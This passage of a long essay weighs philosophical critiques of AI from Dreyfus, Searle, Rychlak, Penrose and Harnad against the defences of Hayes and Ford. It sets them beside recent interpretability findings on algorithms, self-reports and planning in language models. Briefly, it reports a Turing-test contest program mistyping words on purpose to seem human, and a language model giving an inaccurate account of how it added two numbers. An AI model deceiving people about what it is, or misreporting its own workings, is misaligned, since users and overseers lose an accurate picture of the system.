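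The comparison also works better against some critics than others. Newcomb, Dreyfus and Penrose each predicted that a machine would fail to do something, so a machine that does it counts against them. Searle made no such prediction. An aeroplane moving through the air under control is plainly flying, but Searle denied that a machine's behaviour could show in the same way that it understands, so using the analogy against him assumes that he was wrong.

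Harnad used aircraft to make the opposite point. A computer can simulate an aeroplane in every detail without leaving the ground, and he thought that a computer simulating a mind likewise does no thinking. Hayes and Ford compared a computer and a brain to an aeroplane and a bird, whereas Harnad compared them to a flight simulator and an aeroplane. Both comparisons are consistent with the facts about flight, so those facts can't show which comparison is right.

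The analogy also needs a counterpart to aerodynamics, which explains both kinds of wing. Hayes and Ford thought computation was that counterpart. Ford (2019) was more cautious in the abstract of a later talk, writing that perhaps "computation itself is the air that provides lift for the wings of thought". Engineers could test aerodynamics on both metal and feathered wings. The critics denied that anyone had a comparable theory of thought, and the comparison with flight does not answer that objection.

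### Giving up the imitation of people

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford also used flight to argue about what AI should be for. They described inventors who fixed beaks to the front of their machines or built wings that flapped, and somebody who patented a feathered flying suit at the turn of the century. Imitating birds was reasonable as long as nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. But progress came when the Wright brothers and others treated lift, power, stability and steering as separate problems and solved them by any means that worked. Experimenters discovered the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by working with artificial flyers, and only then could they recognise it in a gull's wing.

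Hayes and Ford wanted AI to make the same change, and to look for general principles of cognition instead of trying to build an artificial person. They gave several reasons for abandoning the Turing test:

- **It looks for the absence of a difference.** If the judge can't tell the machine from the person, the machine may be intelligent or the judge may have asked poor questions.
- **It can't measure partial success.** A program that seems human in 90 percent of what it types will almost always fail.
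- **It rewards deception.** One winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on the test, sometimes mistyped words on purpose and corrected them at human speed.
- **It depends on what people currently expect of machines.** Some Loebner judges decided that a woman was a computer because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

Hayes and Ford also thought most people had misread Turing. In his original game, a man pretends to be a woman, and a judge has to tell him from a real woman. Turing then asks what happens if a machine takes the man's place. On a literal reading, the machine has to be as good as a man at passing for a woman. Hayes and Ford connected this with Turing's life as an openly gay man whom the British authorities prosecuted, and suggested that he wanted researchers to think about what it means to be human in a human society. If so, they said, they had no need to reject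 his goal.

Hayes and Ford considered expert systems a success. People called these programs brittle because they worked only in the field they were built for, but in their view this was no more a fault than a lawnmower's inability to prepare a tax return. Hayes and Ford looked forward to "useful idiot savants" that could either mow a lawn or prepare a tax return.

This is a good defence of useful software, but it gives up some of what the critics had attacked. A journalist wrote in The Atlantic in 1994 that AI was a backwater, because nobody had written a program that could converse convincingly. Hayes and Ford replied that he was right if the field's aim was to pass the Turing test. The critics hadn't invented that aim, since Hayes and Ford themselves quote a 1993 textbook that defined AI as the attempt to build a symbol system that can reliably pass the test.

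The comparison with flight was already familiar. An article reprinted in Creative Computing (1977) described how much effort people had wasted on flapping wings. Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010) later turned the comparison into satire. In it, a sceptical bird discusses the "Tern Test", which requires a machine to convince an average bird that it is also a bird. The sceptic doubts that anyone will ever reproduce the delicate arrangement of feathers that flight requires.

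Ford and Hayes returned to the theme in 1998 in *On Computational Wings*, named after a section of the earlier paper. In *Cognitive Orthoses*, Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015) compared AI to glasses, which improve a person's sight but "would never pass a Turing test for being an eye". They observed that the critics' complaint had changed in about ten years from "you can't do it" to "you shouldn't do it", just as some opponents of flight had gone from calling it impossible to calling it dangerous. Ford himself, though, had no high hopes for computers that could ponder their own existence, according to Science News' *Mind Expanding Machines*.

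Researchers now use the term ‘human-centred AI’ for the aim of helping people instead of replacing them. *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2025) quotes a definition very close to Hayes and Ford's, as well as somewhat different descriptions from companies such as IBM.

The rejection of imitation has done less well as advice on how to build capable machines. Language models are first trained to imitate human writing on an enormous scale. This training produced programs that converse fluently, which Hayes and Ford thought computers might never do. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* attributes the power of modern systems to the way they extend structures already present in human thought and language.

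Hayes and Ford could fairly reply that a language model copies what people write, not how their brains work, and that further training has taken models beyond their human examples in fields such as mathematics. But that reply depends on the distinction between copying parts and copying behaviour, which their analogy blurs. Inventors who glued on feathers were copying a bird's parts, while the Turing test requires a machine to copy only behaviour, and copying behaviour turned out to be a very good way to start.

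### Alchemists, mirrors and epithets

The critics were the first to make an unflattering comparison from history. In 1965 Dreyfus likened AI researchers to alchemists, whose early successes with some substances had encouraged them to keep trying to turn lead into gold. He reissued his book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The alchemist comparison is a useful warning against assuming that early progress will continue, but it has the same weakness as the comparison with Newcomb, because Dreyfus chose the alchemists for how their story ended. Even that ending is less clear than it seems, since physicists have learned to turn one element into another by methods the alchemists never imagined. This fits Dreyfus's view in 1965 that AI needed a different sort of machine.

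Harnad described his opponents almost as patients, with a "characteristic symptom" of being lost in the hall of mirrors, where people mistake their own interpretations for a mind in the machine. He also compared those who expected a second mind in Searle's head to a little boy searching a dung heap for a pony. Unlike some of the personal remarks about Searle, Harnad's included an argument that his opponents assumed the right program produces a mind in order to defend that same claim against a counterexample. This argument is weaker against Perlis, who claimed only that a second mind was possible.

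*The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence* (1991), which appeared in the same magazine as the Newcomb awards, complains that the debate had produced "a great deal of heat but little light". It proposes that AI researchers examine their own foundations, including whether some metaphor other than computation might serve them better.

Daniel Robinson of Georgetown University blamed both sides for name-calling in *A Homily on a Simile*, his introduction to a collection of essays that came out of a debate at Yale. He objected to AI enthusiasts who accused their opponents of infecting science with religion or of being "greedy" to be more than machines. He also objected to critics who called the enthusiasts "Godless materialists" or mere machines themselves. But Robinson was a critic of AI himself, and in the same paragraph he disparaged people trained in science and technology, though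 more politely, by explaining the name-calling as the result of their not really being at home in the world of deep reflection.

### Whether the critics were a movement

In 1992 Hayes, Ford and Adams-Webber wrote of an "anti-computational intellectual movement". The critics certainly had connections to one another. Dreyfus and Searle taught in the same department, Rychlak discussed the Chinese room in his book, and Searle and Edelman agreed about what a simulation could do. Hayes and Ford said in their award citation that Dreyfus had inspired several of the other winners.

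Robinson's essay comes closest to presenting a common case. He lists three arguments and says that together they show AI must remain artificial. The first is Searle's Chinese room. In the second, he argues that the brain receives only electrical signals from nerves, so no mechanism in it could translate them into the scene a person sees. The third is Gödel's theorem. If the second argument works, it counts against brains as well as computers. Searle could not have accepted it, because he held that brains cause minds. The argument from Gödel also fits poorly with Searle's, since it is meant to show that a computer can't match what people do, and Searle was willing to suppose that it could.

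The collection's contributors disagreed in similar ways. The neurophysiologist John Eccles looked for mental freedom in quantum probabilities at the junctions between nerve cells. Robinson objected that probabilities could never produce the certainty of a logical proof. The philosophers Hywel Lewis and Anthony Flew both found the usual case for AI unconvincing, but Flew worried that Lewis had not ruled out Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the body, while Robinson thought Descartes deserved a better hearing.

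The critics shared an opponent but not a theory. Several independent arguments for one conclusion would strengthen it, but arguments with conflicting premises can't all be sound, so the number of eminent people who rejected AI is weak evidence that AI would fail. Defenders, for their part, couldn't refute the critics all at once. The mistake in Rychlak's logic doesn't weaken Searle's argument, and neither does a machine that refutes Dreyfus's forecasts.

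Rychlak's admirers later offered a more charitable explanation of such quarrels. At a 2002 meeting of the American Psychological Association in Chicago, one of them used his philosophy of science to explain why psychologists so often talk past one another, and a later article based on the talk included AI among its examples. The speaker hoped that psychologists who understood the sources of their disagreements would respect each other's work instead of trying to win by politics. This explanation fits Rychlak's argument with Glassman about the thermostat, since both men accepted the same facts about the furnace and disagreed about what counts as a purpose. It doesn't fit the argument about exclusive "or", because Hayes and Ford understood Rychlak's claim about computer hardware, and the claim was false.

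## Where the two sides really disagreed

The critics and defenders of AI disagreed about four questions, and people did not always line up the same way on each. Some of the disagreements could be tested, but several of the critics' claims could not be refuted by watching a machine, because they did not rule out anything a machine might do.

| Claim | Behaviour that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Dreyfus: nobody can write down common sense as rules | A rule-based program shows ordinary common sense |
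| Penrose: no computation can imitate the outward signs of consciousness | A computer passes for a person however long the questioning lasts |
| Rychlak: a computer's logic cannot connect a meaning with its opposite | A program gets from one side of a distinction to the other |
| Rychlak: a machine has no purposes of its own | None |
| Searle: running a program is not enough for understanding | None |
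| Searle: computation exists only for an observer | None |

Programs already do what the third row describes, although language models still make mistakes with negation. The last three claims are about what goes on inside a machine. In the 1990s people could only argue about that, but researchers can now read every number in a running neural network and change any of them. This work, called interpretability, is relevant to all four questions.

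### Is it a fact that a machine runs a certain program?

Hayes wrote that it "seems to be simply a fact that software does exist", though he found it peculiar because it is the only kind of engine that can be sent down a telephone wire, and because lawyers could not decide whether to patent it as machinery or copyright it as text. Most of the critics agreed with him that software exists. Searle complained that even Penrose and Dreyfus treated whether the brain is a computer as a straightforward factual question.

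Searle thought that whether something is computing depends on how an observer interprets it. In Preston's reconstruction of his argument, whether a woman is thinking about Paris doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, so computing can't be enough to make something think about Paris.

Searle wrote in The New York Review of Books that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically digital computers, but he did not say that nobody could. A good definition of a digital computer would therefore count against his view. It would count against his opponents if every definition that fitted real computers also fitted everything else.

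Something close to that happened in 2025. Researchers test whether a network uses a particular algorithm by swapping parts of its internal state between runs. Suppose a language model has to complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". It might check whether the giver was named first or second, and then pick the other person. If so, it must record the giver's position somewhere. Researchers can replace that record with one from a sentence in which the first person gives, and the model should then answer "Kristi" instead of "Juana".

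The record is hard to find because trained networks spread information over many overlapping units, whereas Chalmers had required a separate physical region for each part of a program's state. Researchers therefore first use what they call a map to translate the units' activity into a new set of variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, provided the network is large enough and meets a few other conditions. One condition is that no layer loses any information about the input. Each input then produces its own pattern of activity, as each tap left its own mark on the wall in Searle's argument, and a complicated enough map can match those patterns to the states of any algorithm for the task.

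In their tests, a complicated map made the swaps work every time, even on untrained language models, whose connection strengths were still random and which could not complete the sentence. With linear maps, which can do little more than rotate the activity, the swaps worked almost perfectly only in a fully trained model.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recognised this as a stronger version of the argument about the wall. They accept that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but say that only some of them explain what it does. In their example, a child sees two pairs of pictures, such as two diamonds and two smiling faces, and has to say yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. The obvious algorithm compares the first two pictures, then the second two, and then the two results.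 If the child uses it, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. An algorithm that a researcher attributes to her through a complicated map gives no reason to expect this.

Two researchers who attribute different algorithms to the same network can test their claims by seeing which algorithm better predicts its behaviour in new kinds of cases. Centaur's critics did something similar when they changed its instructions. Examples held back from training are not enough, because the maps for the untrained models worked on those too. Searle could object that what counts as a good explanation depends on what people want to know, and Geiger and colleagues agree. But whether a prediction comes true does not depend on the observer, so on this test, saying that a network runs a certain algorithm is about as factual as most claims in science. It doesn't follow that running the algorithm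 is enough for a mind.

### What is a person's own account evidence of?

Rychlak held that a theory of reasoning must take the reasoner's point of view. Dreyfus trusted experts' experience of their own skill, and Searle's argument relied on the man in the room saying that he understood no Chinese. In the symposium by Hayes and colleagues, Harnad called the man's word "the most direct and commonsense kind of evidence". McCarthy thought people observe very little of what their brains do, and Hayes thought the man's report was irrelevant.

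But some defenders of AI did use testimony as evidence. Newell and Simon built their theory on what people said while solving puzzles, though they treated the remarks as data that a theory had to explain, never as the theory itself. So the real disagreement was about what such reports can establish.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate much of the model's computation using units called features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". They then traced which features activated which others, and checked the result by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

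When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated that the answer was near 92. Another set computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method people learn at school. It had learned to explain sums from what people write. Anthropic cites such limits on a model's ability to describe its own workings as a reason to look inside it instead of just talking to it, and adds that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

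The result supports McCarthy, because it shows that a system can do something well and describe its own method wrongly. It is weaker evidence against Harnad, because the man in the Chinese room is reporting whether he understands Chinese, not how he does it. Someone can be right that she recognises her sister's face without knowing how she recognises it.

The same study identified a step of reasoning without asking the model to explain itself. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". Before it answered, features for Texas became active, though the prompt did not mention Texas. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Rychlak thought that an onlooker's description would always leave out something essential to reasoning. It is hard to say what this description leaves out, except perhaps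 the decision to draw the inference at all, which is a question about purpose. But Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small part of what the model was doing.

Hayes had said he would be persuaded that the man was really running the program if the man could no longer answer in English. It is harder to say what would have persuaded Harnad that there was a second mind in the man, since the man had already reported finding nothing. An independent measure of understanding might settle the matter, but researchers would first have to check it on people who plainly do or don't understand something. They would identify those people partly by asking them, so even a computationalist has to begin with some testimony.

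### Can purpose come from parts that have none?

Rychlak was more isolated on this question than he seemed. Glassman thought that a thermostat and a shivering man both pursue a goal through ordinary causes. Kelly accepted that the same event could be described both mechanically and in terms of purpose. Searle, whom people usually count as Rychlak's ally, held that brains cause minds even though a single nerve cell doesn't want anything. He doubted only that a program could cause a mind.

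One part of purpose can be tested. If a woman is walking to a shop for milk, her destination affects which way she turns. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply this idea to language models, which write one word or piece of a word at a time. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition. Both definitions are stricter than asking whether researchers can read the later word from the model's internal state, because a model may contain information it never uses.

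The simplest case is a choice between "a" and "an". The correct continuation of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an", because the word after it will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five models of the Qwen-3 family, and only the largest, with 14 billion adjustable numbers, got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right. Suppressing the features for the coming word made "an" less likely, and boosting them in cases where a model had failed made "an" more likely.

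Rhyme requires a longer plan. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the middle of the line changed as well as its end, so that it led up to "habit". They also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70 percent of the time. With "green" inserted after a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night". The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

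Other models plan less, or plan differently. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger Qwen models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40 percent of the time, but their lines led up to it no better than the original lines had. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This had a large effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where it changed the rhyme in up to 63 percent of completions. Qwen and Llama models, including one more than twice Gemma's size, kept relying on the last word of the first line for the rhyme. The main test used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models was large.

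How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly a model's computation before it starts to answer is related to each part of the answer. The relation was strongest for the next few tokens (words or pieces of words) when the model was producing strings from a formal grammar, but it extended much further when the model had to find a path. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the rhyme intervention on open models. The intervention had a detectable effect for 247 pairs of a prompt and an inserted word, and in all of them it worked only at the last token of the prompt. This shows where the intervention can influence the text that follows, but it doesn't show that the models compose a line to reach a chosen word.

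The evidence for planning towards a rhyme is therefore strong for Claude 3.5 Haiku and mixed for the other models. But one clear case is enough to show that parts without purpose can produce it, if purpose requires only choosing earlier words to suit a later one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation is all arithmetic, and it chose "like a starving" because "rabbit" was coming.

Rychlak would have said that having a purpose of one's own requires more than Claude did when it wrote a couplet, since somebody asked for the couplet and the model never considered whether to write it. But people also get many of their aims from others. Glassman would have been wrong if some step in a person's choice had turned out to have no physical cause. Rychlak named no comparable finding about machines that would have proved his own view wrong. No experiment can settle the rest of their disagreement until both sides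 agree on what makes a purpose somebody's own.

In his talk *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Pakaluk (2026) makes a case much like Rychlak's. He says AI has no purpose beyond "the operational goal of predicting the next token". That describes how engineers train a model, but not everything the trained model does, since the model represented "rabbit" several tokens before producing it.

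Pakaluk mainly argues that a machine can't genuinely contradict itself. When Socrates caught people in a contradiction, they blushed, and some people change their lives after discovering one. A chatbot will assert that snow is and is not white if a user wants it to, and nothing happens to it. Rychlak had claimed only that people grasp a meaning together with its opposite. Pakaluk adds the premise that to understand something is to become one with it, so a contradiction harms the person who holds it. This premise is new, but it doesn't rule out any behaviour by a machine. If a machine found and corrected all its contradictions, Pakaluk could still say that it was only repairing a fault. He also says that an AI exists in separate sessions and so has no life for a contradiction to spoil, but companies could build chatbots that don't work this way.

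### Hand-written rules or all computation?

Some people say that modern AI has refuted the critics and others say that it hasn't weakened their arguments, but the two groups often have different critics in mind. Dreyfus mainly criticized programs that followed rules written by people. Searle's and Penrose's arguments apply to anything that works by an algorithm, including a trained neural network.

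Suppose one unit of a network receives the numbers 2 and 3 along connections with strengths 0.5 and −0.2. It calculates 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) = 0.4 and passes the result on. In many networks it would pass on 0 if the result were negative. A language model consists largely of such steps, repeated billions of times. Training is another calculation, which might change 0.5 to 0.51 because that slightly reduces the error. The man in the Chinese room could do all of this with pencil and paper. Penrose's argument applies too, since somebody can write down both the network and its training as procedures. Dreyfus cared instead that nobody had chosen 0.5 or could say what it stood for.

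The matching task makes this division less sharp. Some researchers had argued that only a symbolic system could learn to judge whether two pairs are alike. Geiger and colleagues describe a neural network that learned the task from examples and generalised beyond them. When they applied a simple rotation to the network's internal activity, they found the same algorithm that psychologists had proposed, which compares the items within each pair and then compares the results. So Dreyfus was right that nobody needed to write the rules, but a network may still learn to follow rules from examples.

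The defenders also disagreed about how much they were defending. Newell and Simon's hypothesis about physical symbol systems was a definite claim, and anything intelligent that wasn't a physical symbol system would have refuted it. Hayes called computationalism "a research direction, not a philosophical claim". A research direction can't be false, but it can fail to produce results, and by that standard the success of neural networks counts in favour of computationalism.

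*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, a 2025 essay, defends the philosopher Robert Hanna's case against all computation. It quotes his remark that every AI, however sophisticated, "is nothing but a digital computer". This is a fair description of current systems, and it makes clear that he means neural networks too.

One of Hanna's arguments combines Dreyfus's regress of rules with the limits on computation that Penrose used. Any list of examples fits many rules. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to a thousand, then add 4". Hanna holds that no mechanical procedure can determine which rule is right, and that people do it by creative judgement. But people also see only a limited number of examples. They usually agree on how to continue, and a trained network usually continues in the same way. To show that people do something no machine could, Hanna would need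 to show that they get it right in cases where every procedure fails, the step that Penrose's critics disputed.

He also argues that anyone who can pretend to be a machine can't be one, because pretending to be something requires being something else. But pretending requires only believing that one is something else. For example, a man who was adopted but doesn't know it can still pretend to be adopted.

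The essay does add one new premise, that all human mental activity is conscious, including what people ordinarily call unconscious. Hanna calls this the Deep Consciousness Thesis. If it is true, McCarthy and Simon were wrong to explain recognition by mental steps that nobody is conscious of. The essay uses the thesis to argue that a machine without consciousness could not perform all the cognitive functions that a person can. But the thesis is about how people think, and a machine may reach the same result without thinking as they do. A child and a pocket calculator can both divide 91 by 7, although only the child is conscious of doing it.
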